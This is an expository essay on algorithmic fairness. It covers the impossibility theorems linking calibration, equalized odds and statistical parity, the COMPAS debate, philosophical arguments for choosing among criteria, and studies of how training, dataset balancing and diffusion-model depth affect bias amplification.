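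For example, if the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, then x, the average score of people without the outcome, must equal 1 − y in A and (1 − y)/4 in B, where y is the average score of people with the outcome. If y is 0.6 in both groups, x must be 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B.

The criteria don't conflict when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three requirements, although it doesn't distinguish between people. More informative scores may also meet them, but sometimes only by making predictions less accurate for one group. In the hiring example, half of each group is qualified, so the employer could satisfy every group criterion by reversing a random 37.5% of A's test results, which would make A's test as inaccurate as B's. If the employer then hired everyone who passed, it would hire 300 qualified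 people from A instead of 450, without hiring any more from B.

The theorem holds for scores from any source, so it applies to human judgment as well as machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) notes that researchers had already found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests by the 1970s.

### How statistical parity fits in

Statistical parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their selection rates is

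(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

If 50% of group A and 20% of group B have the outcome, a system with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups selects 35% of A and 20% of B. With these base rates, the two groups are selected at the same rate only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The system would then select people with and without the outcome equally often, so it would be useless for telling them apart.

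Statistical parity and predictive parity can both hold for a single yes-or-no decision. A system could flag 200 of the 1,000 people in each group and be right about 120 of those 200. It would catch 24% of the 500 people with the outcome in A and 60% of the 200 in B. But when base rates differ, a score can't be calibrated within groups and also have the same distribution in both, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate.

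Smola and Smola also prove a broader result, which gives their paper its name. Suppose a model satisfies a finite list of criteria that compare averages between two groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, some other comparison of this kind will still show a difference, even when base rates are equal. Satisfying a finite list of criteria therefore can't prove that a model is fair. This standard is very strict, since the remaining difference could be harmless. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether it matters depends on how the model is used.

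### When equality is only approximate

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict remains even if a score only has to meet their three requirements approximately. As the permitted violations shrink toward zero, either the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection.

Smola and Smola give a version that is easier to use. For scores that are calibrated within groups, it becomes

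p_B × d₁ + (1 − p_B) × d₀ = (p_A − p_B) × (1 − y_A + x_A).

d₁ is group A's average score minus group B's among people with the outcome, and d₀ is the same difference among people without it. The left side is a weighted average of these two differences. On the right side, y_A is the average score of people in group A with the outcome, and x_A is the average score of those without it.

With base rates of 50% and 20% again, if scores in A average 0.6 for people with the outcome and 0.4 for people without it, the gaps between the groups must average 0.24. If the score separates people better, with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the gaps must average only 0.06. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

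Better prediction worsens the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds, because TPR − FPR grows as prediction improves. For COMPAS, this difference was 27 percentage points for Black defendants and 29 for White defendants, and the base rates were 12 points apart. If both groups had the same error rates at about this level of accuracy, their selection rates would have differed by only about 3 points. Instead, COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants. Differing base rates alone therefore can't explain why COMPAS was so far from both statistical parity and equalized odds, though moving closer to them would have meant giving up predictive parity.

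### What the theorems assume

The proofs treat the recorded outcome as the true one. For COMPAS that outcome is arrest, and Chouldechova points out that many offenders are never identified. According to FBI figures, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

In the earlier example of violent reoffending, the two groups behave identically but have different rearrest rates, so the criteria conflict when applied to rearrests. By contrast, the flawless predictor of medical spending satisfies equalized odds and calibration for spending, but it still passes over people who are sicker than some of those it selects.

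Having equal numbers of people from each group doesn't prevent the conflict either, since both groups in the worked example have 1,000 members. A builder could also delete 600 of the 800 people without the outcome from B's training data, so that half of the remaining 400 have it. But the model will still be used on a population in which only 20% of B has the outcome. If it has learned that the groups' base rates are equal, it will overestimate the risk for people in B.

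Resampling can also hide a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize base rates. The result appeared fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study. Audit studies typically compare how employers treat matched applicants from different groups.

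The theorems also assume fixed base rates, although people may change their behavior in response to a system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly according to what is at stake for them. A system can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity if it leads the same share of each group to comply. But if complying is generally harder for one group, equal compliance requires higher stakes for that group, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

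### How closely a system can meet several criteria

Most organizations use a looser standard than exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore asked in *The Possibility of Fairness* how often two groups could have similar false positive rates, false negative rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses) and positive predictive values.

They first counted the combinations of rates, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfy Chouldechova's formula. If the rates could differ by up to 5 points, solutions existed for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. The invented rates below show why a moderate difference in base rates is manageable.

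| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 29% | 11% |

Groups A and B differ by no more than 5 points on every measure except the base rate. Allowing the same small differences between A and C still leaves their false positive rates 21 points apart.

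Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering exams, school performance, loans, diabetes and US census data. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and an attribute such as sex or race, a program searched for a selection of people that kept each group's rates between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They used ratios because a tolerance of 5 percentage points would allow one group a false positive rate of 0.2% and another 4%, twenty times as high.

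The program found a solution for at least one number of selected people in 29 of the 32 cases. The gap in base rates did not fully determine the result. For one exam in Ukraine, no solution existed for male and female students, although their base rates were only 6 points apart (11% and 4%). For travel times in the census data, solutions existed for racial groups whose base rates differed by up to 21 points, as long as the program selected between 5% and 55% of people. Dividing people into smaller groups tends to make the task harder. For income, base rates differed by up to 20 points between racial groups and up to 30 points between groups defined by both race and sex.

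These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that anyone could find them in practice. The program used everyone's true outcome to select people, while a real model has to predict outcomes from the available inputs.

The tolerance also becomes less meaningful when a system selects few people, a situation that Bell and colleagues consider especially promising. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a system has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false positive rate of 2% in both groups. It correctly selects 15 of the 500 people with the outcome in A and 24 of the 200 in B. The false negative rates are 97% and 88%, well within the permitted ratio. But the true positive rates are 3% and 12%, so people with the outcome are four times as likely to be selected if they belong to B. If selection brings a job or a loan, many people would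 object to calling this equal treatment.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, tried to improve existing models instead. Their method sorts people into bands by score, then moves some of them at random into other bands, with different probabilities for each group. It looks for the smallest changes that bring the gaps in statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity within chosen limits. The table shows two of their tests on data they had not used to choose the changes. Smaller gaps are better, and an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

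| | First test, before and after | Second test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.747, 0.747 | 0.832, 0.831 |
| Statistical parity gap | 0.012, 0.009 | 0.021, 0.011 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.027, 0.017 | 0.033, 0.014 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.109, 0.099 | 0.147, 0.155 |

The method improved statistical parity and equalized odds with almost no loss of accuracy, but it hardly changed predictive parity, and those small changes could easily be due to chance. Each figure is also the largest gap in any single band, and small gaps can add up across bands. If one group's share is one percentage point higher in each of ten bands above a cut-off, its selection rate will be 10 points higher.

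Smola and Smola measured how much predictive performance a system loses under equalized odds when it can use a different, partly random cut-off for each group. They used data on income for men and women, income for White and non-White Californians, and COMPAS scores for Black and White defendants, splitting each dataset at random in ten ways. In all 30 cases, exact equalized odds reduced performance only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, as in the hiring example, where the employer equalized error rates by making A's test worse.

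## Deciding which fairness criterion to apply

A system can rarely meet every fairness criterion, so someone has to judge which ones matter for the decision at hand. Researchers disagree most about whether a gap in error rates between groups is unfair in itself, is a sign of some other unfairness, or means very little.

### Equal treatment of equal risks

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that builders should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can and apply the same cut-off to everyone, set by weighing harms against benefits. If detaining a defendant before trial does harm c and preventing a crime has benefit b, detaining someone with a risk r of offending does more good than harm when r is greater than c/b. A court that values preventing a crime at twice the harm of a detention should detain people whose risk is above 50%.

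Suppose every defendant in two groups has a risk of either 80% or 20%, and the court knows these risks exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 80%, detained | 500 | 200 |
| Risk of 20%, released | 500 | 800 |
| Detained but would not have offended | 100 | 40 |
| Everyone who would not have offended | 500 | 680 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
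| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, yet the false positive rate is more than three times as high in group A as in group B, only because more of A's members are high-risk. To bring A's rate down to B's, the court would have to release about 353 of the 500 high-risk people in A while detaining every high-risk person in B. It could instead raise B's rate to A's by detaining 120 low-risk people in B, 96 of whom would not have offended.

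Corbett-Davies and Goel did a similar calculation for violent reoffending in Broward County, the source of ProPublica's COMPAS data. They started with a cut-off of 25% for everyone and found that the optimal way to equalize false positive rates was to use about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. (The paper prints these figures in the opposite order, but its argument only works in this one.) The court would then jail some White defendants whose risk it considers acceptable and release some Black defendants whose risk it considers too high. The victims of those released defendants would mostly come from the defendants' own communities.

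A false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. If police start arresting another 500 people in group A for minor drug offenses, each with a 20% risk, the court will release them all. Since 400 of them would not go on to offend, the false positive rate drops from 100 in 500 (20%) to 100 in 900 (11%).

Treating people with equal risk equally may require a model that takes group membership into account. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cut-off held women to a stricter standard.

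The argument depends on accurate risk estimates. If police arrest people in A more readily than people in B for the same conduct, some people in A with a recorded risk of 80% are less dangerous than people in B with the same figure. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and also make exceptions for scarce resources and for decisions that affect other people. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Long would set different cut-offs where mistakes harm one group more, as when excessive bail does more harm to people already disadvantaged.

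### People with coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests the criteria on a case that is clearly fair. Each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

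| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed, and this predictor violates ten of them, including statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The violations arise because the coins in room B are closer to even and therefore harder to predict. The impossibility proofs can't explain them, since the base rates are equal. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, because coins labeled 60% land heads 60% of the time in any room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still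 be evidence that something is wrong. The conclusion covers predictions, and Hedden allows that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that we can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times. A court can't release the same defendant repeatedly, so it relies on records of other people who seem similar. Viganò and colleagues argue that relying on these records conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, and that predictions made this way may have to meet extra conditions, such as equalized odds.

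This exposes a gap in the coin argument, but it doesn't explain why equal error rates would make up for being judged on other people's records. Hedden gives a second version, in which the scores predict something like loan default and people again go to the rooms at random. Error rates can still differ between rooms, even though nobody's room affects their score.

I think the more important difference is that nobody can make a coin easier to predict, while an employer can often learn more about an applicant.

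The test in the earlier hiring example was less accurate for group B, and a better test could have shown which members of group B were qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard, proposed by Lazar and Stone, under which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builders could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin predictor meets this standard because nobody can improve it, while the hiring test fails if such an improvement is possible.

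### What calibration leaves open

Hedden defends calibration on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old White woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome rate is 80% for White people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 67.5% for women, 92.5% for men and 70% for White women aged 20. A judge can't tell from calibration by race which of these rates applies to Emily, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

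Builders can reduce the problem by checking more groups, but this doesn't remove it. Hu also argues that examples like the two rooms hide the difficulty, because the people in them have no characteristic except their room.

Calibration also permits obvious mistreatment. Suppose the court in the detention example ignored everything that distinguishes high-risk from low-risk people in group B. Everyone in B would get a score of 32%, which is the group's base rate, so the scores would still be calibrated. The court would detain 500 people in A and nobody in B, although 200 people in B are just as dangerous as those detained. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighborhoods regardless of individual applicants' finances.

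Some philosophers propose weaker requirements. Eva's "base rate tracking" requires only that differences between groups' average scores match differences between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that even this conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is necessary, because in ordinary hiring we don't usually think that a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias.

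### Unequal error rates as evidence

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Every decision rule balances two kinds of mistake. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent, while airports search many harmless travelers to catch one terrorist. It would be unfair for a court to convict Black defendants on less proof than it requires for White defendants.

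Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants, as if the court worried more about failing to identify a dangerous person when that person was Black.

But Hellman acknowledges that the ratio also depends on base rates. In the detention example it is 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B, although the court weighs both kinds of mistake identically for everyone. A difference in the ratio is therefore a reason to suspect unfairness, and doesn't prove it. Hellman gives two reasons to investigate, both of which are stronger when a group has suffered discrimination:

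- The data may be wrong, as when arrests reflect police practices as well as crime. A large gap makes it worth spending more on better data.
- The data may be right but reflect an earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, a model that counts education against them uses past mistreatment to justify treating them worse now. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

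Equal error rates are not reassuring on their own, either, as the flawless predictor of medical spending shows.

Hellman suggests two forms of redress. One is to make mistakes less harmful, for example by offering high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. The other is to make fewer mistakes, which may mean letting a model use race to determine which other facts matter. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending for White defendants but not for Black ones. But Hellman would not allow cut-offs that differ by race.

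The legal scholar Aziz Huq would consider a system's effects on everyone, including crime victims, who are often of the same race as the offender. Hellman replies that a benefit to other people can't make up for unfairness to those who receive scores. An exam that wrongly fails many well-prepared men is unfair to them, even if less skilled men who never took it find jobs more easily as a result. Hellman's reply is persuasive about what each defendant can complain about, but a legislature deciding whether to use risk scores at all should also consider the victims.

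### When discrimination shapes the recorded outcome

Many researchers reject statistical parity because, as Hedden notes, even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ between groups. This objection is weaker when the recorded outcome is wrong.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group would do a job well. Supervisors give good ratings to all 500 in group A but to only 300 of the 500 in group B. A model that predicts ratings perfectly recommends 500 people from A and 300 from B. Measured against the ratings, it makes no errors, so it satisfies calibration and equalized odds. It fails statistical parity, which compares selection rates and is the only main group criterion that doesn't use the label.

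Equalizing selection rates doesn't identify the 200 good workers whom the supervisors underrated, though. If the employer has 800 jobs and hires 400 people from each group, it must choose 100 people from B with poor ratings. If it chose them at random, about 29 would be good workers, and it would turn away 100 good workers from A. A work test that doesn't depend on supervisors would be better for both groups. Statistical parity is therefore most useful when no such test exists and there is good reason to think the groups are about equally qualified.

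The case is different if the ratings are accurate but fewer people in B can do the job because they went to worse schools. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call a model unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns, even when past discrimination caused them. Hedden suggests that the best response may lie outside the model, such as changing the tax code or using different cut-offs for different groups. Those who favor statistical parity can answer that an employer controls whom it hires, but not schools or taxes.

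### Criticism of fairness metrics

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that all these criteria focus on too narrow a question. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. Similarly, Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that treating a conflict between statistics as an impossibility of fairness in general is "mistaking the map for the territory".

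Hiring software lends some support to Narayanan's criticism. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists testing one video interview tool digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate, the candidate's scores rose. A program that picked applicants by coin toss would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds, so auditors who check only those criteria can't tell a useful product from a worthless one. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself distracts from a broken hiring process.

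Other harms come from the lack of a way to appeal decisions, or from political choices that no formula can settle. In 2016, White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. A metric can measure that gap, but the public has to decide how much of it a company should be responsible for closing.

The main reply is that metrics expose harms that would otherwise go unseen. A defendant who sees only their own score can't tell that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. Narayanan accepts that public scrutiny of such disparities has led to real changes. For example, Amazon dropped its résumé screener, and British police changed a tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighborhoods. Narayanan also says it is unclear whether work on fairness metrics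 delays deeper reform or merely fails to bring it about.

In an earlier textbook, Narayanan and co-authors wrote that metrics can serve as diagnostics but should never be constraints. This fits most of the evidence here, since forcing a metric to be equal across groups can leave both groups worse off. But ruling out constraints entirely seems too strict, because a limit on disparities can be useful when nobody can correct a flawed label.

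### A procedure for choosing

The arguments above lead to four questions to answer before choosing a criterion, assuming that the system predicts something useful and that the decision itself is legitimate.

1. Can the label be trusted? If its errors differ by group, look for a better outcome before comparing calibration or error rates. If there isn't one, compare selection rates and consider whether the groups are likely to differ in reality.
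2. Who bears each kind of error? A wrongly detained defendant loses their freedom, while a wrongly released one may harm someone else. If the same mistake costs one group more, a single cut-off may not treat the groups equally.
3. Does the decision give help or impose a burden? For help, compare true positive rates, which show how many of the people who need it receive it. For a burden, compare false positive rates. A gap that looks unfair when a high score leads to jail may look harmless when it leads to support.
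4. Is the resource scarce? If not, the decision-maker can judge each person against a cut-off based on costs and benefits. If it is, every place given to one person is a place denied to another, so the people just above and just below the cut-off need the closest comparison. It is also worth asking whether the limit is real, since money spent on prediction could sometimes pay for more places.

In the health program, spending was the wrong label, and diagnoses and blood tests come closer to measuring need. The program gives help, places are limited, and the worst mistakes fall on sick patients who miss out. This suggests ranking patients by illness and checking that patients at the cut-off are equally ill in each group. But if each group has 100 seriously ill patients, those in A with eight conditions and those in B with six, and the hospital has 100 places, ranking by illness gives every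 place to A. Equal true positive rates would give each group 50 places, which offers seriously ill people in both groups the same chance but turns away 50 of the sickest. People who agree on all four answers can still disagree about which allocation is fairer.

Pretrial detention burdens defendants, and arrests are a doubtful label whose errors vary by offense and place. Detention isn't scarce in the same way, since jailing one defendant doesn't usually require releasing another. A court with trustworthy risk estimates has good reason to use one cut-off for all groups and to check the data if their false positive rates differ. Hellman would also want the court to consider whether the scores compound past injustice. The level of the cut-off may matter more than the choice of criterion. Narayanan cites a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of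 a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people at extremely high risk, and that no existing tool can identify them. In the detention example, a cut-off above 80% would detain nobody, so both false positive rates would be zero.

Jobs are a scarce benefit, so the main comparison in hiring is the share of qualified applicants the employer hires from each group, called the true positive rate. That requires a trustworthy measure of who is qualified. An employer with a reliable work test can compare true positive rates, while one with only supervisors' ratings has more reason to look at selection rates. If the test is less accurate for one group, the employer should improve it before adjusting the numbers. The hardest case is an accurate test on which one group does worse because of poor schooling. Some people would hire the applicants most likely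 to do well today, and others would accept somewhat lower expected performance to avoid passing on the earlier disadvantage.

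## Training a model and choosing among equally accurate ones

An ordinary training program minimizes the average error over all the training records, regardless of which fairness criterion its builders choose. That average can fall while one group's errors stay high.

Suppose a simple model can use only one of two inputs. The table shows how often each input leads to the right answer.

| | Group A | Group B | 900 people from A, 100 from B | 500 people from each |
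|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Second input | 70% | 80% | 71% | 75% |

Training selects the first input in both datasets. When 900 people come from A, the group's size determines the choice. When the groups are equal in size, the first input is selected because it is 25 points more accurate than the second in A and only 20 points less accurate in B. A builder could instead minimize the error rate of whichever group has the highest one. That would favor the second input, which is 70% accurate in the group where it does worse, compared with 60% for the first, but it would lower average accuracy in the balanced data by 2.5 points.

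### Learning the majority first

A large neural network can learn to use both inputs, but it may learn one much later than the other. Training usually uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the total error fastest. If most records come from one group, that group largely determines the direction.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this process in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They write the total error as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. They assume that the minority's records are few and vary little, so that L₀ has only a weak effect on the slope and curvature of L. Under this assumption, each solution to the full problem lies very close to a "stereotypical" solution that fits the majority alone. Almost everywhere else, a step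 that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error. The network learns what is specific to the minority only near the end of training, when the steps are tiny.

Their simplest example has a single weight, x. The majority's error is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's is 0.01(x − 10)²/2, which is lowest at 10. The total error is lowest at about 0.099. If x starts at −20 and the step size is 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the stereotypical solution, and about 456 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to 0.099. Even then, x is 9.9 away from the value that is best for the minority, because one weight can't fit both groups. Longer training therefore helps only if the model has enough capacity to fit both.

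Bachoc and colleagues also trained image classifiers on ten types of object after deleting most of the pictures of one type. They recorded how much training the classifiers needed to reach 90% accuracy overall, and how much more they then needed to reach 90% on the rare type. The table gives the extra training as a percentage of the initial training.

| Network (number of weights) | 1% of the pictures kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
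|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (543,000) | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 (11 million) | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101 (42 million) | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

In census data about income, the minority was women with high incomes, who made up 3% of the records. The model needed 416% more training to reach the same accuracy for them as it had overall. If overall accuracy had reached 90% after 10 passes through the data, the model would have needed about 42 more passes to reach 90% for these women. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would have stopped training long before then.

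These experiments support Hooker's earlier point about stopping training too soon. However, they mostly measure accuracy on the training records, so they show when a network fits the minority but not how well it will predict for new people. The lag also disappeared when the classes were nearly balanced, so the theory can't explain disparities in balanced data.

### When predictions exaggerate the data

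Bias amplification means that a model's predictions tie a group to an outcome more strongly than its training data do. In imSitu, a collection of pictures labeled with actions, women appear cooking twice as often as men. Models trained on it predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

A model can amplify an imbalance in its data simply by giving the most likely answer. If two thirds of the people in a set of blurry kitchen pictures are women, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the women from the men, the best guess for every picture is "woman". A model that guesses this way is right two thirds of the time, but it labels 100% of the people as women when only 67% are.

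In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing the data prevents amplification. They used imSitu and COCO, a collection of pictures labeled with the objects in them. They kept only pictures of people and deleted pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. This reduced COCO's training data from 22,826 pictures to 6,156.

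To measure amplification, they trained a second model, called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the labels alone, such as "plate" or "skis". They trained another attacker to guess gender from the first model's outputs. Each attacker's accuracy measures leakage, the amount of information about gender, with 50% for pure guessing. A model's mistakes also make gender harder to guess, so the researchers added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the model. They defined amplification as

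Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a),

where λ_M(a) is the leakage from a model with accuracy a, and λ_D(a) is the leakage from true labels with enough random errors to bring them down to the same accuracy.

They then tried adversarial training, in which a critic model predicts gender from the network's internal representation of the picture. Training minimizes the network's error minus a multiple of the critic's error, which favors representations that make gender hard to predict. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which accounts for both missed labels and false ones and is 100 for a perfect model.

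| Training | Leakage from the model | Leakage expected at that accuracy | Amplification | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original data | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced data | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| COCO, original data, adversarial | 64.9% | 60.4% | 4.6 | 52.5 |
| COCO, balanced data, adversarial | 54.9% | 52.4% | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| imSitu, original data | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
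| imSitu, balanced data | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| imSitu, original data, adversarial | 62.7% | 56.0% | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| imSitu, balanced data, adversarial | 57.5% | 52.9% | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Balancing the dataset made gender almost impossible to guess from the labels, but amplification stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things nobody had labeled. Suppose children appear in 40% of all pictures of women and 20% of all pictures of men. A model that treats a child as a sign of cooking will raise the cooking score for twice the share of women as men, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so nobody could balance everything else in the pictures.

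Adversarial training on the original data cut amplification by about half on COCO and two thirds on imSitu, while lowering F1 by only 1.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. Balancing the data alone lowered accuracy far more because it discarded so much of it. Covering the people in COCO with black boxes reduced amplification to 5.3 but hid many of the objects, so the F1 score fell to 41.8.

The measure may overstate amplification. The attacker received the model's outputs as graded scores but the labels only as yes or no, and graded scores carry more information. Leakage is also different from unequal treatment. A model could recognize plates equally well in pictures of men and women while its scores still revealed the person's gender.

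In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall and colleagues used simple images with artificial groups to study when models amplify bias. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class the model was meant to predict. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their models recognized actions less well than objects and amplified bias about twice as much for actions.

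### Why removing gender is difficult

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for visual cues to gender in COCO and another image collection, OpenImages. They trained classifiers to predict gender from altered pictures and scored them on a scale where 50% is random guessing and 100% is perfect. With the whole person hidden behind a rectangle, the score was still 70.8% on COCO and 63.0% on OpenImages. A model given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture scored 58.0% and 59.1%. One likely reason is that many pictures of men show grassy sports fields.

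Meister and colleagues examined the adversarial method that Wang and colleagues used and found that 76.8% of the information it removed came from the scene, not the person. A sports field gives a clue to gender but also helps a model recognize a ball, so removing every such clue would eventually harm recognition. They recommend measuring results separately for each group and using methods that take groups into account, instead of trying to make a model blind to gender.

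Results for adversarial training were also mixed in a newer test by Raumanns and colleagues, who trained models to classify skin lesions on datasets with different shares of men and women. With balanced data, even their ordinary model did about equally well for both sexes. When men made up most of the training data, adversarial training reduced the gap in accuracy only slightly. The researchers ran no significance tests, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

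### Depth and sampling in image generators

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their builders choose the network's depth, or how many layers of processing it has. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained models of different depths on the same photographs of celebrities, 41.7% of whom were men.

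| Encoding blocks in the network | Men among the generated faces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.3% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 30.4% |
| 6 | 28.9% |

A network with two blocks but about as many weights as the six-block one produced 40.9% men, so the number of weights doesn't explain the drop. Hakemi and colleagues argue that deeper networks use more abstract descriptions, which merge similar training pictures, and that the majority tends to dominate each merged description.

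A simple vote shows how merging can exaggerate a majority. Suppose 60% of the pictures are of women, and the network replaces each random group of three with whatever most of them show. Women then make up 65% of the results. Merging those results in threes raises the share to 72%. If the pictures are evenly split, the share stays at 50% however often the network merges them. In this account, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiments, balancing the data would prevent amplification. Hakemi and colleagues tested the even split only by simulating merging, and did not train a model on balanced pictures.

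In Bachoc and colleagues' experiments, the larger classifiers learned to classify the minority sooner, but in this study the deeper generators produced fewer pictures of the minority. Builders therefore can't conclude from these studies that larger or smaller networks are fairer in general.

The settings used to generate pictures can also affect how often they match a stereotype, even without retraining the model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a "portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps it used to remove noise. The share of pictures that matched the stereotype of a male lawyer ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so the share of women ranged from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 77. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so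 a user could choose fewer steps with little loss of quality.

Roos and colleagues also varied how strictly smaller models, trained on deliberately skewed data, followed requests. Strict settings exaggerated the skew in the training data, while looser settings with fewer steps could reduce it below the original level. They could not say whether Stable Diffusion itself amplifies bias, because its training captions differ from users' requests, which makes a baseline hard to establish. Earlier work they cite, by Seshadri and colleagues, found that this difference explained much of the apparent amplification.

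### Compression, privacy and random seeds

Hooker's evidence that compression and privacy protection reduce accuracy most for rare groups dates from 2021 and earlier, but the reason still applies. One common form of private training limits how much any single record can change the model, then adds random noise to the total. If each record can contribute at most 1 unit and the noise is typically around 50 units, the noise hides a pattern shared by 20 records but not one shared by 900. Compression often removes the weights that matter least for average accuracy, so it is likely to remove a weight that helps with only 20 people in 1,000.

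The random seed has a less predictable effect. This number determines a training program's random choices, such as the order in which it reads the records. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, varying only such random elements. The gap in selection rates between White and non-White people often differed by about 20% between the highest and lowest models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5%.

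### Searching for a less discriminatory model

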